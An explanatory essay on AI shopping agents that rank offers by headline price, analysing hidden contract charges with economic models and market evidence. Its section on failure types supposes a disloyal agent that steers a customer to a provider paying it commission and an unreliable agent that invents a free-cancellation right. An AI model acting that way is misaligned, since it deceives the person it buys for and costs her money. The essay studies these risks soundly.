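# Hidden contract terms and AI agents that shop by headline price

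## What a comparison agent does and what the headline price leaves out

A comparison agent is an AI system that searches for offers, compares them and sometimes signs a contract on a customer's behalf. The customer describes the job in ordinary language, and the agent works out where to look, what to read and which offer to put first. Price comparison websites have long compared offers, but an agent built on a language model can also read them and, increasingly, fill in the order form. Lists of offers are usually sorted by headline price, the single advertised figure, such as the monthly charge for broadband, the daily rate for a hire car or the annual premium for a travel policy.

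The headline price can mislead. Suppose a customer needs home broadband from 1 January and tells her agent to find the cheapest deal at a given speed. Two offers qualify. Provider A advertises £23 a month on a 24-month contract and raises the monthly price by £4 every April. Provider B advertises £27 a month, holds that price for two years and lets customers leave at any time. The agent compares £23 with £27 and signs with A.

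| Period | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 3 × £23 = £69 | 3 × £27 = £81 |
| April to the next March | 12 × £27 = £324 | 12 × £27 = £324 |
| April to December | 9 × £31 = £279 | 9 × £27 = £243 |
| Two years | £672 | £648 |

So A, the deal with the lowest headline price, ends up costing £24 more than its rival. The customer is £12 ahead with A by the end of the first March, keeps that lead for a year, and has lost it by the end of June in the second year.

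Now suppose she moves house after 14 months. Her monthly payments total £366 with A and £378 with B, but A also charges £20 for each month left on the contract. The ten remaining months add £200, bringing A's total to £566. The agent has done exactly what she asked, but its choice costs her £188 more than B would have.

Two kinds of information were missing here. The first was an unstated attribute, which is a feature of a deal that matters to the customer but was not in the instruction. In this case it was freedom to leave the contract, which mattered because the customer might move house. People regularly leave such details out, often because they seem too obvious to mention. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon may not think to add that she has a suitcase. The second was a shrouded attribute, which is a charge or feature that the seller makes hard to see when the customer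 chooses. The standard example is the price of ink, which a shopper seldom finds next to the price of the printer.

A customer may leave an attribute unstated even when the provider hasn't shrouded it. Since January 2025, British providers have had to give mid-contract price rises in pounds and pence, a requirement on which the UK Government's *Telecoms Consumer Charter* builds. Provider A's £4 rise would therefore be visible, but it still didn't affect the ranking. A provider can also shroud an attribute that the customer has stated, as when she asks for a deal with no exit fee and the fee is in an appendix that the agent never opens. An agent that read every clause would find the fee, but that wouldn't help a customer whose agent doesn't know which clauses matter to her.

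### Four groups of omitted terms

The terms that a headline price omits fall roughly into four groups: later prices, contingent charges, limits on leaving, and quality or cover. The groups overlap a little, but an agent needs different information to deal with each.

Later prices are what the customer pays once the advertised figure stops applying. The most familiar kind follows a teaser rate, a low introductory price that rises after a set period, as when a streaming service costs £1 a month until spring and £12 afterwards. Later prices also include Provider A's April rises and whatever a provider charges if the customer does nothing when the contract ends. Customers notice these increases when they arrive. According to Ofcom's *Latest telecoms and pay-TV complaints revealed* (2026), complaints to the UK telecoms regulator about mobile services rose in the last quarter of 2025, after O2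 and some other providers announced mid-contract rises. An agent can calculate later prices from a published schedule like A's, but it has to estimate them when the seller keeps the right to change its prices.

A contingent charge is a fee that falls due only if something happens, such as a credit card's late-payment fee or a bank's charge for using the card abroad. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, built a simulated car-hire market around two such charges, with language models playing the renters, their assistants and the sellers. The sellers list a daily rate of about $70, although each rented day costs them $80, and recover the difference through a twenty-clause agreement. It includes a refuelling charge of up to $15 if the car comes back with the tank less than seven-eighths full, and a charge of up to $12 for a pre-selected add-on bundle unless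 someone cancels it before a deadline. A renter who overlooks both can pay about $97 for a car listed at about $70.

How much an agent should add to the headline price for a contingent charge depends on the customer as much as on the contract. A careful driver with a free hour before returning a rental car pays no refuelling charge. An agent can read in the agreement that the charge is $15, but it needs some idea of the renter's day to judge whether she will pay it.

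One limit on leaving is the exit fee, a charge for ending a contract early, such as the £200 above or the sum a gym charges a member who moves to another city. Lock-in is the broader term for anything that makes it harder to leave a supplier, including fees, minimum terms and effort. Someone who has used her broadband company's email address for ten years is locked in even without a fee, because leaving would mean telling everyone she knows that her address has changed.

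Effort alone can stop customers from cancelling. In Huang and Xiao's market, timely cancellations reached 97% of rentals when assistants had authority to cancel the add-on online, but at most 13% when the seller accepted cancellations only by phone. Regulation can remove some of the effort. Britain's One Touch Switching lets broadband customers deal only with the new provider when they switch, though it leaves the exit fee in place.

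An exit fee is technically a contingent charge, because it is due only if the customer leaves early, but it deserves separate treatment because leaving is the customer's remedy for nearly everything else on this list. If exit is free, a teaser rate saves a little money for anyone who reliably leaves before it ends. If the same rate comes with a 24-month term and an exit fee, the customer must either pay the higher rate that follows or pay to leave.

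The headline price also leaves out the quality of the service and, for insurance, which events the insurer will pay for. One travel policy costs £9 less than another but excludes skiing. One broadband provider answers the phone and another doesn't. Ofcom's figures for the same quarter show that TalkTalk and Vodafone had the highest rates of broadband complaints. But an agent can't add a complaint rate to a monthly charge without deciding how much money a week of lost broadband represents to the customer. A retired couple and someone who works from home would give very different figures.

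### Incomplete objectives, disloyalty and error

Suppose three agents each sign our customer up with Provider A. The first is disloyal. It belongs to a company that collects £40 from A for every new contract, and it steers her there even though it has identified B as the better fit for her. The second is unreliable. It tries to help but misreads the terms, takes £23 as the price for the full two years, or invents a right to cancel free of charge. The third has an incomplete objective. It takes no commission and reads every term correctly, but she asked for the cheapest deal and it interpreted "cheapest" as the lowest headline price, so it picks A at £23 over B at £27.

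The customer gets the same bad contract from all three agents, but the fixes differ. Removing the commission fixes the disloyal agent, and accurate data about the two offers fixes the unreliable one. Neither helps the loyal and accurate agent, which already has accurate data and no commission. A more capable model with the same objective would probably reach A faster. An auditor comparing the instruction with the agent's log would find nothing wrong.

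The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, draws part of this distinction in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). It separates the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" from the risk of errors, which faithful agents can also make, for instance when a language model fabricates information. An incomplete objective doesn't fit neatly into either category. The closest example is in an illustrative case study of an agent that manages a household's shopping and finances, where the CMA includes choices that don't reflect the consumer's preferences among "erroneous switching decisions".

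There is a case for the word "erroneous". A sensible friend who heard "find me the cheapest broadband" would take it to mean the cheapest over the time the customer will have it, not just until the end of March. On this view, an agent that ignores a published price rise has misunderstood plain English, which is a kind of incompetence. This seems right for the April rises, and an agent shouldn't need special instructions to count them. The house move is different, because an agent can't infer from the word "cheapest" that the customer's landlord is thinking of selling. It has to learn that from her, or from something she has let it see.

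In practice the three failures overlap. An operator that earns money from Provider A can justify ranking it first because A does have the lowest headline price. An incomplete objective can therefore conceal an agent's disloyalty. It also rewards sellers for moving charges out of the advertised price and into the rest of the contract, which makes the failure more systematic than an occasional unlucky choice.

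### What these agents do at the end of 2026

The broadband case is slightly ahead of common practice. In March 2026 the CMA found that most consumer-facing AI still helped customers decide and left them to act. The exceptions were narrow and included early shopping agents that could "search, compare and initiate simple actions with user confirmation". *Agentic AI and consumers* describes, as an illustration of what might come, a household agent that looks for better deals on utilities, insurance and broadband and carries out the switches its user approves.

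Industry people were little more optimistic in June. *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) describes a conference panel at which Matt Maher, who runs the research firm M7 Innovations, said that a customer could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase. He blamed security protocols, missing standards and retailers that block outside agents. Another panellist, the head of a company that makes shopping agents, said that OpenAI had moved away from Instant Checkout, a feature that let people buy things inside ChatGPT.

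In September Meta released Muse, a personal agent for email, shopping and other errands. Schenck reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) that users can ask it to find a deal on a purchase, and that it makes its own plan and proceeds once they authorise it. A separate agent called Sentinel helps check that Muse does nothing online that the user hasn't approved. Ingham reported in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026) that Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada by early November.

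Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes an agent that can keep comparing options after the customer closes the app but must return to her at checkout. Meta says that every purchase needs separate approval, even if she has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Meta's named partners include Currys, Marks & Spencer, Trainline and easyJet. For a kettle or a train ticket, the price at checkout is usually close to the full cost, so the customer mainly needs to check that the agent has chosen the right item. GeekRadar gives the example of a correct price for the wrong shoe size.

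Approval is a weaker safeguard for a contract that runs for two years. If the screen shows Provider A at £23 a month, our customer sees what she asked for and approves it. The approval step would protect her if it showed the total for each contract, £672 for A and £648 for B, along with the £20 charge for each month she leaves early. But an agent that had worked out those numbers would already have ranked B first. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta has also promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising. That promise concerns the agent's loyalty, and an agent that kept it perfectly could still choose A.

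If the advice is good, it may matter little whether the agent or the customer cancels an add-on. Huang and Xiao compared assistants that only advise with assistants that can also cancel the add-on themselves. Simulated renters cancelled in time on 36% of rentals without help, 93% with advice, and 97% when the assistant could cancel for them. But these renters read the terms on more than 80% of days, whereas field tracking of real shoppers puts the share who open a software licence between 0.1% and 1%. People who ignore small print may also ignore their assistant's advice, so the 93% probably overstates how often real renters would cancel in time.

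Few telecoms customers use AI to compare deals yet. Ofcom found in September 2026 that 8% of adult UK internet users had dealt with an AI service about telecoms in the past year, and 3% had used one to compare prices, products or services (Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom – 1 in 12 UK adults use AI to help manage their telecoms services*). Ofcom treats agents that select a broadband deal and prepare it for the customer's approval as a future development, and agents that monitor an account and sign the customer up to better deals as a later one. In *Exploring what impact the adoption of AI could have* (2026), Ofcom judges that its current rules give firms enough certainty for now, but expects new difficulties soon over transparency, accountability and "meaningful customer consent".

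## Why choosing the lowest headline price selects for bad terms

A headline price can be low because the provider is efficient and the whole deal is cheap, or because the seller collects much of the money through other charges. An agent that always picks the lowest headline price will sometimes get the first kind of deal, so the agent that signed our customer up with Provider A may just have been unlucky. But sorting by headline price favours both kinds, so the top offer tends to have unusually large charges outside its headline.

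### Selection when no seller is trying to mislead

Suppose the agent has 20 offers for the same service. Write T for the total cost of an offer to this customer and H for its headline price. Write S for its hidden charges, which here means everything she will pay that the headline leaves out. Then

H = T − S

Suppose that total cost and hidden charges are independent and each follows a bell curve across the offers, with a standard deviation of £30 for total cost and £40 for hidden charges. The headline price is total cost minus hidden charges. The variance of a difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the standard deviation of the headline price is the square root of 30² + 40², or £50.

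The lowest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The winning headline is therefore about £93 below the average headline, and the agent will probably report a saving of £93. Because total cost and hidden charges both follow bell curves, they contribute to that £93 in proportion to their variances. Total cost accounts for 900 of the total variance of 2,500, or 36%, and hidden charges account for the other 64%. So the winning offer really costs only about £34 less than the average offer, and its hidden charges are almost £60 higher than average.

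An agent that could see total cost would choose the cheapest of the 20 offers, which is on average 1.87 × £30 = £56 below the mean. The customer's regret, meaning the cost of the offer chosen minus the cost of the best offer available to her, is therefore about £56 − £34 = £22.

For any number of offers, let k be the number of standard deviations by which the lowest draw falls short of the mean, and write σ for a standard deviation:

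- apparent saving = k × σ(H)
- true saving = k × σ(T)² ÷ σ(H)
- best possible saving = k × σ(T)

Searching more widely raises k, which is 1.16 for five offers and 2.51 for a hundred. With a hundred offers, the true saving rises to £45, so the customer gains from the wider search. But the apparent saving rises to £125 and the regret to £30, because the extra offers include both more bargains and more offers with extreme small print, and the agent can't tell the two apart.

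So far the rule has been wasteful but still better than choosing at random. That changes if the offers with the largest hidden charges also tend to be the most expensive overall. In the table, the 20 offers and the two standard deviations are the same as before, and only the correlation between total cost and hidden charges changes. A perfectly informed agent would save £56 in every row.

| Correlation | Apparent saving | Extra hidden charges per £1 off the headline | True saving |
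|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £93 | £0.64 | £34 |
| 0.5 | £67 | £0.77 | £16 |
| 0.75 | £49 | £1.00 | £0 |
| 0.9 | £34 | £1.53 | −£18 |

At a correlation of 0.75, each pound off the headline price comes with an extra pound of hidden charges, so choosing the lowest headline price is no better than picking at random. Above 0.75, it is worse. At 0.9, the agent reports a saving of £34 on a contract that costs £18 more than average, and a longer search would increase the loss.

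The threshold of 0.75 is the standard deviation of total cost divided by that of hidden charges, 30 ÷ 40. If hidden charges vary less than total cost does, this ratio is above 1. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the lowest headline price then beats a random pick however strongly the two are correlated. Ranking by headline price is therefore a reasonable shortcut for train tickets but a poor one for contracts with large charges in the small print.

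The result of the first calculation depends heavily on the assumption that total cost and hidden charges are independent, which implies that a seller who puts £10 more in the small print tends to list a headline price £10 lower. If sellers instead set their small print without regard to their headline prices, the seller with the lowest headline price would have average hidden charges, and the whole apparent saving would be real. That seems less likely where firms have similar costs and must recover them somehow, like the car-hire sellers in Huang and Xiao's simulation.

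### When the objective leaves attributes out

Employers face a version of this problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides her effort between several tasks, some of which her employer can't measure well. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for each measured result. In the main version of the model, how tiring the work is depends only on her total effort, not on how she divides it, so a bigger bonus for one task leads her to spend less time on the others.

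Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and the ability to speak and write well in order to drill the basic skills in the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents could be right to prefer a fixed wage. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on any task that competes with it for attention, and sometimes the best bonus is zero. (That does rely on teachers doing a decent job without a bonus.)

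In the broadband market, the provider corresponds to the worker and the agent's price ranking to the bonus scheme. A provider that takes £2 off its monthly price moves up the list and wins customers, but it would win none through the ranking by spending the same £2 on answering the phone or letting people leave free of charge. This result holds only if the two uses of the money compete. A more reliable network might cut complaint calls and so reduce costs, and then price and service would improve together. Reducing exit fees or April price rises brings no such saving, so the provider has to recover every pound it gives up from somewhere else.

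An agent could also treat offers within a few pounds of each other as tied and choose between them on other grounds, which would be the counterpart of a smaller bonus in the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers who can't measure and reward the work they care about should restrict a worker's other activities. An agent that rejects contracts with an exit fee above a set amount restricts sellers in roughly this way.

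A comparison agent doesn't get tired or need to ration effort, so its behaviour needs a different model. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but limited resources keep her from having more of everything. The robot keeps changing the world in whatever way raises its score.

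They prove that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. Suppose the robot has stopped while some unmentioned attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could get a higher score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase one that does count, so it can't have finished.

Suppose, for example, that a travel insurer lets customers build their own policy, and an agent is told to get the lowest premium. It will choose the highest excess (the part of each claim that the customer pays), remove the baggage and cancellation cover, and cut medical cover to the minimum the insurer will sell. The theorem applies only when an agent can adjust the attributes, either directly, as here, or by negotiating. An agent choosing from 20 fixed contracts can't change their terms, so the arithmetic of selection applies instead.

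Someone travelling with one small rucksack may be happy without baggage cover, so an attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a further theorem giving two conditions under which a robot optimising an incomplete objective may help at first but eventually makes the person worse off. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are typically enough for this: the fifth £10 off the premium matters less to the customer than the first, and loses her more cover. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. In their example of a system that recommends online content, the designers care about four things but can put only two in the objective. Whichever two they choose, total value eventually falls below where it started.

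Consumer contracts differ widely on the second condition. Provider A's exit fee can't exceed £480, even for a customer who leaves on the first day. A traveller without medical cover has no such limit and could owe a foreign hospital more than she earns in a year. Laws that set minimum terms help by limiting how bad a contract can be on attributes that customers forget to mention.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to avoid this problem. One is to hold fixed every attribute the objective leaves out, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. An agent would then look only for a cheaper version of the customer's existing contract, with the same term, cover and exit rights. But it is hard to know what to hold fixed, since nobody has a full list of what the customer cares about.

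The other is for the person to revise the objective as she sees what the robot does. In the worst case even this fails, because the robot could wreck something unmentioned before she can react, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately. Revision works better if the robot never wastes resources, so that it cuts an unmentioned attribute only as far as it must to improve a mentioned one. An objective built from the attributes she currently cares about most will then leave her better off, as long as she updates it before the robot goes far. So an instruction that worked for last year's contract may be wrong for this year's if she has since started working from home.

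### Sellers who know how the agent ranks

Sellers can also see which offers win and adjust their own. In the standard model of how they do this, from Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), firms sell a basic product along with an add-on, such as a printer and its ink. The paper cites a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine.

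In the model's first stage, each firm sets a headline price and an add-on fee, and decides whether to show or hide the fee. Showing it costs nothing. In the second stage, buyers choose a firm. Careful buyers consider the fee even when they can't see it, and can make some effort in advance to avoid it. Careless buyers compare headline prices and don't think about a hidden fee. In the last stage, everyone who hasn't avoided the fee pays it. Something outside the model, such as regulation or the point at which customers would walk away, caps the fee.

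Suppose a seller spends £100 to provide a year of online photo storage. Each order includes a free trial of a printing service, which costs the seller nothing to provide. Unless the buyer cancels within 30 days, the seller charges £60, the most it can get away with charging. Buyers would pay £10 to avoid the trouble of remembering to cancel and finding the right page. Half of buyers are careless, and competition leaves each seller a margin of £10 per customer.

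A seller who hides the fee sets it at £60 and collects it from the careless half, which brings in an average of £30 per customer. A seller who shows the fee collects it from everyone but can charge only £10, because everyone would cancel at any higher price. Hiding the fee therefore brings in £20 more per customer. In general, Gabaix and Laibson find an equilibrium with hidden fees whenever the share of careless buyers is greater than the cost of avoiding the fee divided by the maximum fee. Here that threshold is 10 ÷ 60, or one in six, well below the one half of buyers who are careless.

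The seller needs £110 per customer to cover its £100 cost and make a £10 margin. It expects an average of £30 per customer from the hidden fee, so it advertises a price of £80. A careful buyer pays £80 and spends effort worth £10 avoiding the fee, for a total of £90, or £10 below the seller's cost. A careless buyer pays £140 including the fee, which is £40 above cost. An honest seller with no hidden fee and the same margin would charge everyone £110.

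So the £80 offer costs £20 less than the honest one for a customer who cancels and £30 more for a customer who forgets. Its correct rank depends on how likely the particular customer is to cancel on time.

Advertising the hidden charge does not help the honest seller. If it tells everyone about the £60 charge and offers £110 with no tricks, a careless buyer learns that she can get the rival's storage for £90 by cancelling the trial. The honest seller has then paid for an advertisement that shows her a better offer from its rival. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The rival has no reason to educate her either, since it earns £60 more from her if she stays careless.

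Their careful buyers also follow a rule that an agent could copy. They assume that a hidden fee is as high as it can be, whatever the headline price. If every buyer did this, firms would gain nothing by hiding fees, so they would all show them. An agent that instead treats an unstated exit fee as zero gives sellers a reason to hide it.

British bank overdrafts are a good real-world example. Armstrong and Vickers (2012), in *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges*, use 2006 data collected by the Office of Fair Trading, then the consumer regulator. Most current accounts had no monthly fee as long as the customer stayed in credit. A payment that took a customer over their limit cost about £23 on average, and such charges brought in more than 30% of the banks' current-account revenue. More than three-quarters of accounts incurred none, while about 1.4 million customers paid over £500 each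 in the year. Only 5% of customers said these charges were an important factor in choosing a bank, and about a quarter of those who paid one said they hadn't known it existed.

Customers who never went overdrawn got free banking partly at the expense of those who did. In a 2009 judgment on overdraft charges, the UK Supreme Court mentioned the description "reverse Robin Hood exercise", though with a disclaimer.

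Armstrong and Vickers show that whether more careful buyers, or more people with careful agents, would end this depends on how many there are. The table applies the pricing rules to the photo-storage example. The careful buyers' totals include the trouble of cancelling when they cancel.

| Careless buyers | Headline price | Fee | Careful buyers' total | Careless buyers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
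| 50% | £80 | £60, hidden | £90 | £140 |
| 20% | £98 | £60, hidden | £108 | £158 |
| 10% | £100 | £10, shown | £110 | £110 |

As the share of careless buyers falls from 50% to 20%, fewer people pay the hidden fee, so sellers raise the headline price and both groups pay £18 more. Sellers drop the fee only when the share falls below one in six, and the careless buyers' total then falls by £48. Huang and Xiao looked for this kind of burden on people without assistants in their simulated market and didn't detect one.

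Armstrong and Vickers contrast this with markets in which careful buyers protect everyone else. If some shoppers know every price and buy from the cheapest firm, firms have to keep prices down, which also benefits shoppers who walk into the nearest shop. Comparison agents could create either kind of market, probably depending on what they do. If they help their customers avoid fees, careless customers subsidize careful ones, whereas ranking offers by the total a customer will actually pay gives sellers a reason to cut that total.

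### Whether competition gives the money back

There is a respectable argument that hidden charges matter little, because competition forces sellers to return the hidden revenue through lower headline prices. The seller of photo storage collects £80 from half its customers and £140 from the other half, an average of £110, which is exactly what the honest seller charges. The only real waste is the trouble careful buyers take to cancel, valued at £10 each, or £5 averaged over all customers. On this view, hidden charges move money between customers without raising what they pay as a group, and an agent that always takes the lowest headline price will do about as well, on average, as one that doesn't.

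But an agent buys for one person, not for everybody. That person either will or won't cancel the trial, and she bears the £50 difference between £90 and £140. The argument also requires that the headline price can always fall far enough to return the money to buyers.

Firms often can't cut the headline price far enough to give back all their hidden revenue. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) models this limit as a floor on the headline price. A bank that paid people £60 to open an account, for example, would attract people who took the money and never used the account. In US mutual funds, the law prevents a fund from giving new investors a discount at the expense of existing ones. In the model, if firms don't reach the floor, they get the usual result of cutting the headline price until the hidden revenue is used up and they make no profit.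 If they reach the floor first, they keep the hidden revenue that is left.

Firms could still compete by revealing the hidden charge and undercutting it. Each firm compares its share of the profits from hiding with what it could earn by telling everyone the truth and taking the whole market. Hiding survives if, for every firm,

market share × (floor price + hidden charge − cost) ≥ what informed buyers would pay − cost

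Suppose a payment card is worth £50 to each customer and free to open. It costs the firm £40 per customer to run and brings in £100 per customer in charges that people overlook and can't avoid. If five equal firms all hide the charges, each earns a fifth of the £60 profit, or £12 for every customer in the market. A firm that revealed the charges could sell the card for at most £50, so it would earn at most £10 per customer even if it won the whole market. All five therefore hide the charges, and customers pay £100 for something worth £50. With ten firms, hiding earns each only £6, so one of them will find it worthwhile to reveal the charges.

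Now suppose the card is worth only £35 to customers. No firm can profit by revealing the charges, because nobody who understood them would pay even the £40 that the card costs to run. The charges stay hidden however many firms enter. Heidhues and colleagues conclude that bad products can be more reliably profitable than good ones because they wouldn't survive if buyers understood them.

A better product on the market doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose that, alongside the card worth £50, firms openly sell an account worth £60 for £45, which is what it costs to run. Careful buyers take the account, but careless buyers take the card because it looks free. A firm that explained the card's charges would send its customers to the account, on which competition leaves no profit, so no firm explains them, even with ten or a hundred firms in the market. Heidhues and colleagues think this is roughly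 how actively managed funds with high annual fees survive alongside cheap index funds.

An agent that sorts by headline price ranks the free card first and the account somewhere below it, so it makes the same choice as the careless buyer. The profits from hidden terms also give firms money for advertising and commissions, so the firms with the worst products may have the biggest budgets for reaching agents and the companies that run them.

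Because of the floor, the reassuring argument is most convincing when the headline price is well above zero and sellers can cut it freely, as with a £23 broadband contract. It is weakest for free trials, free accounts and phones with nothing to pay upfront. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that unusually high profits are a sign that the floor is holding prices up. They cite a study of online computer-parts retailers that made surprisingly large profits from confusing price lists, even though their goods were nearly identical.

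All these models treat the number of careless buyers as fixed, but Balzer and Young (2026) let it vary in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*. Their buyers misjudge their own future behaviour, like someone who picks a loan with low minimum repayments because she expects to repay early, and then doesn't. Each buyer can make the effort to foresee this mistake, and does so if the loss she would avoid outweighs the effort.

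The risk that buyers will notice a trap restrains a monopolist. Suppose buyers notice a trap only if it would cost them more than the trouble of spotting it, which is spread evenly across buyers from nothing to £100. Suppose also that the trap has no other costs for the firm. A £50 trap catches half of all buyers and earns an average of £25 per buyer. An £80 trap catches only a fifth and earns £16. The monopolist therefore stops at £50, and even the buyers it catches are better off, because a larger trap would lose too many of the others.

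Competing firms don't have that choice. Each must make its offer look as attractive as possible to buyers who misjudge themselves, because a firm with gentler terms would have to advertise a less attractive offer and would lose those buyers to a rival. Balzer and Young show that competing firms can therefore set deeper traps than a monopolist would. Consumers get back the profits that a monopolist would have kept, so they often still gain overall, but the extra effort of protecting themselves can outweigh this benefit. In those cases fewer people fall into the trap than under monopoly, and a regulator who counted victims could mistake the lower number for success.

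Agents that rank by headline price would strengthen this pressure, because a provider with gentler terms and a slightly higher price drops down the list. Agents that help people see the trap should weaken the pressure, but Balzer and Young find that the effect depends on who gets the help. In their monopoly model, helping the people who find contracts hardest to understand leads the firm to set a shallower trap. Helping mainly people who would have noticed the trap anyway can lead the firm to set a deeper one, because the remaining buyers are the least likely to notice. Comparison agents could have that effect if their first users are mostly people who already read their contracts.

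## How sellers respond to the way buyers rank them

Models of hidden fees predict that sellers will put charges wherever buyers don't look when they choose. Around 2000, computer-parts retailers did this on Pricewatch, a price search engine. A shopper picked a category, such as 128MB memory modules, and got a list of retailers sorted from lowest price to highest, twelve to a page. Dozens of small firms competed on these lists. They did little or no advertising and got most of their customers through Pricewatch, so they cared a great deal about their position.

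Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, measured the value of the top position in a list ranked by price. They recorded the lowest prices for four kinds of memory module every hour from May 2000 to May 2001, and matched them with daily sales from a retailer that owned two of the competing websites. Each website offered three qualities of each module and used the lowest quality to compete for the top of the list.

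Buyers of these cheapest modules were very sensitive to price. Ellison and Ellison estimate an elasticity of −20 or more, so a retailer that raised its price by 1% lost roughly a fifth of its sales. In one category, falling from first to seventh place cut sales by 83%, even though the twelve cheapest offers for a module costing about $63 were on average within $7 of one another.

### How a memory module came to cost $1

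At first Pricewatch sorted by item price alone and collected no information about shipping. Retailers raised their shipping charges, until it was not uncommon to find a module listed at $1 with a $40 "shipping and handling" fee at checkout.

Pricewatch then required every retailer to offer ground delivery for no more than $11, and added a column showing the charge. Many retailers promptly charged $11. Others left the column blank or gave a range. One told customers that orders with standard delivery went to the back of the packing queue and might take two weeks to arrive. Eventually Pricewatch made retailers report their shipping charges and sorted the list by the price including ground delivery. This seemed to work, at least for people happy to wait. Anyone who wanted a module the next day still had to search each website by hand, and one retailer charged $46 extra for next-day delivery,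 which added about $20 to its own costs.

Retailers also saved money by offering worse products and contract terms. Some cheap modules came with no warranty and a 20% restocking fee on all returns, so a customer who sent back a $70 module would lose $14. The processors at the top of the list came without cooling fans. An experienced installer can attach a fan in less than a minute, but a novice may snap off a pin and ruin a $200 chip. Ellison and Ellison heard that most of the cheapest memory modules were poor quality, although better ones sometimes cost only $1 or $2 more wholesale. When the difference was that small, the retailer that supplied their data sometimes sent customers the better module without telling them, because handling returns would have cost more.

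Including shipping in the ranked price stopped retailers from hiding part of the price in shipping charges, but buyers still chose the lowest listed price. A retailer could lower that price by dropping the warranty or buying worse modules. One that advertised a decent module on fair terms would have appeared below dozens of cheaper offers. The restocking fees may have existed before the shipping rules, so the rules didn't necessarily cause them. But sellers had several ways to shift costs to buyers, and Pricewatch had to deal with them one at a time.

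The bell-curve arithmetic for 20 offers gives a rough estimate of what each repair is worth. Ranking by headline price saved the customer £34 out of a possible £56. If adding shipping to the ranked price halves the spread of the remaining hidden charges, from £40 to £20, her saving rises to £47. If sellers then use restocking fees and other terms to bring the spread back to £40, her saving falls back to £34.

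The retailer's profit margin is another sign of how well these tactics worked. In simple pricing theory, a seller's margin as a share of price is one divided by the elasticity (ignoring the minus sign). An elasticity of −20 implies a margin of 5%, and the estimates for the four kinds of module imply margins of roughly 3 to 6%, but the retailer's actual margin averaged about 12%.

Most of that profit came from customers who arrived for the cheapest module and bought a better one. The retailer sold its lowest-quality modules close to cost and made 16 to 20% on the middle quality and 24 to 27% on the best. When a website slipped from first to seventh on the list for the cheapest 128MB module, its sales of the middle quality fell by 66%, holding their price constant. Shoppers couldn't search Pricewatch for a decent module with a reasonable warranty, so they used it to find a few cheap websites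 and then looked around inside them.

The customers who respond to a small price cut are also the least willing to pay for an upgrade. This weakens the competition that would normally force retailers to spend their profit from upgrades on cutting the price of the cheapest module. When one of the websites was first on a 256MB list, 63% of the modules it sold were the lowest quality, compared with 35% when it was tenth. If the basic module makes no profit and an upgrade makes $20, the average sale is worth $7.40 in first place and $13 in tenth, so undercutting rivals is less attractive. Ellison and Ellison estimate that this effect multiplies the simple margin by between 1.7 and 3.5, which is enough to explain most of the gap.

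Pricewatch had retailers enter their own prices. Yahoo! Shopping collected prices automatically, much as a comparison agent does, and did worse. In a 2001 search for the same kind of module, the five cheapest results came from retailers who had got the software to read their price as zero. A person who clicked through could easily see the real price, which was 50 to 100% higher than on Pricewatch.

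### When the law limits a fee

Unlike Pricewatch, which could only change its own list, a legislature can limit the fee itself. Critics of such limits, including the American Bankers Association, predict that banks will recover the money by raising another price. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) tested this prediction in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, using the CARD Act, a 2009 US credit card law.

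From February 2010, the Act stopped banks from charging customers for exceeding their credit limit unless they had agreed to such fees in advance. In August 2010 it reduced the usual late fee to $25, or $35 for customers who had paid late in the previous six months. Before then, many banks charged about $40.

Agarwal and colleagues had monthly data from 2008 to 2012 on 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. The Act covered consumer cards but not small-business cards. The two are otherwise very similar, because banks check the owner's personal credit score for both and many owners use a business card for personal spending. Fees and interest on the two kinds of card moved in parallel before the Act, so any divergence afterwards is probably due to the Act.

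Fees fell most for customers with a credit score below 660, who saved 5.3% of the amount they borrowed, or about $58 per account each year. Those with higher scores had paid fewer fees to begin with and saved less than $8. Savings across the country come to $11.9 billion a year. Banks mostly kept approving purchases over the credit limit but stopped charging for them.

Agarwal and colleagues' best estimate is that banks recovered approximately none of the lost fees through higher interest charges. They can rule out recovery above 61% with 95% confidence, so banks could have recovered half of the money but not all of it. They also found no rise in interest on new accounts large enough to replace the fees, and no detectable cut in credit limits.

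A later paper by Huang and Xiao cites this study for the claim that sellers recovered 66% of lost fee revenue through other prices, and uses that number as a benchmark for its car-hire simulation. The study's own estimate is about zero, and its results rule out a figure as high as 66%.

The Act also required card statements to show the cost of paying only the minimum each month and the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months. The share of customers making the 36-month payment rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. This saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, about one two-hundredth of the saving from the fee limits. The comparison isn't exact, because the disclosure concerned interest rather than fees, but it gives little reason to be enthusiastic about disclosure.

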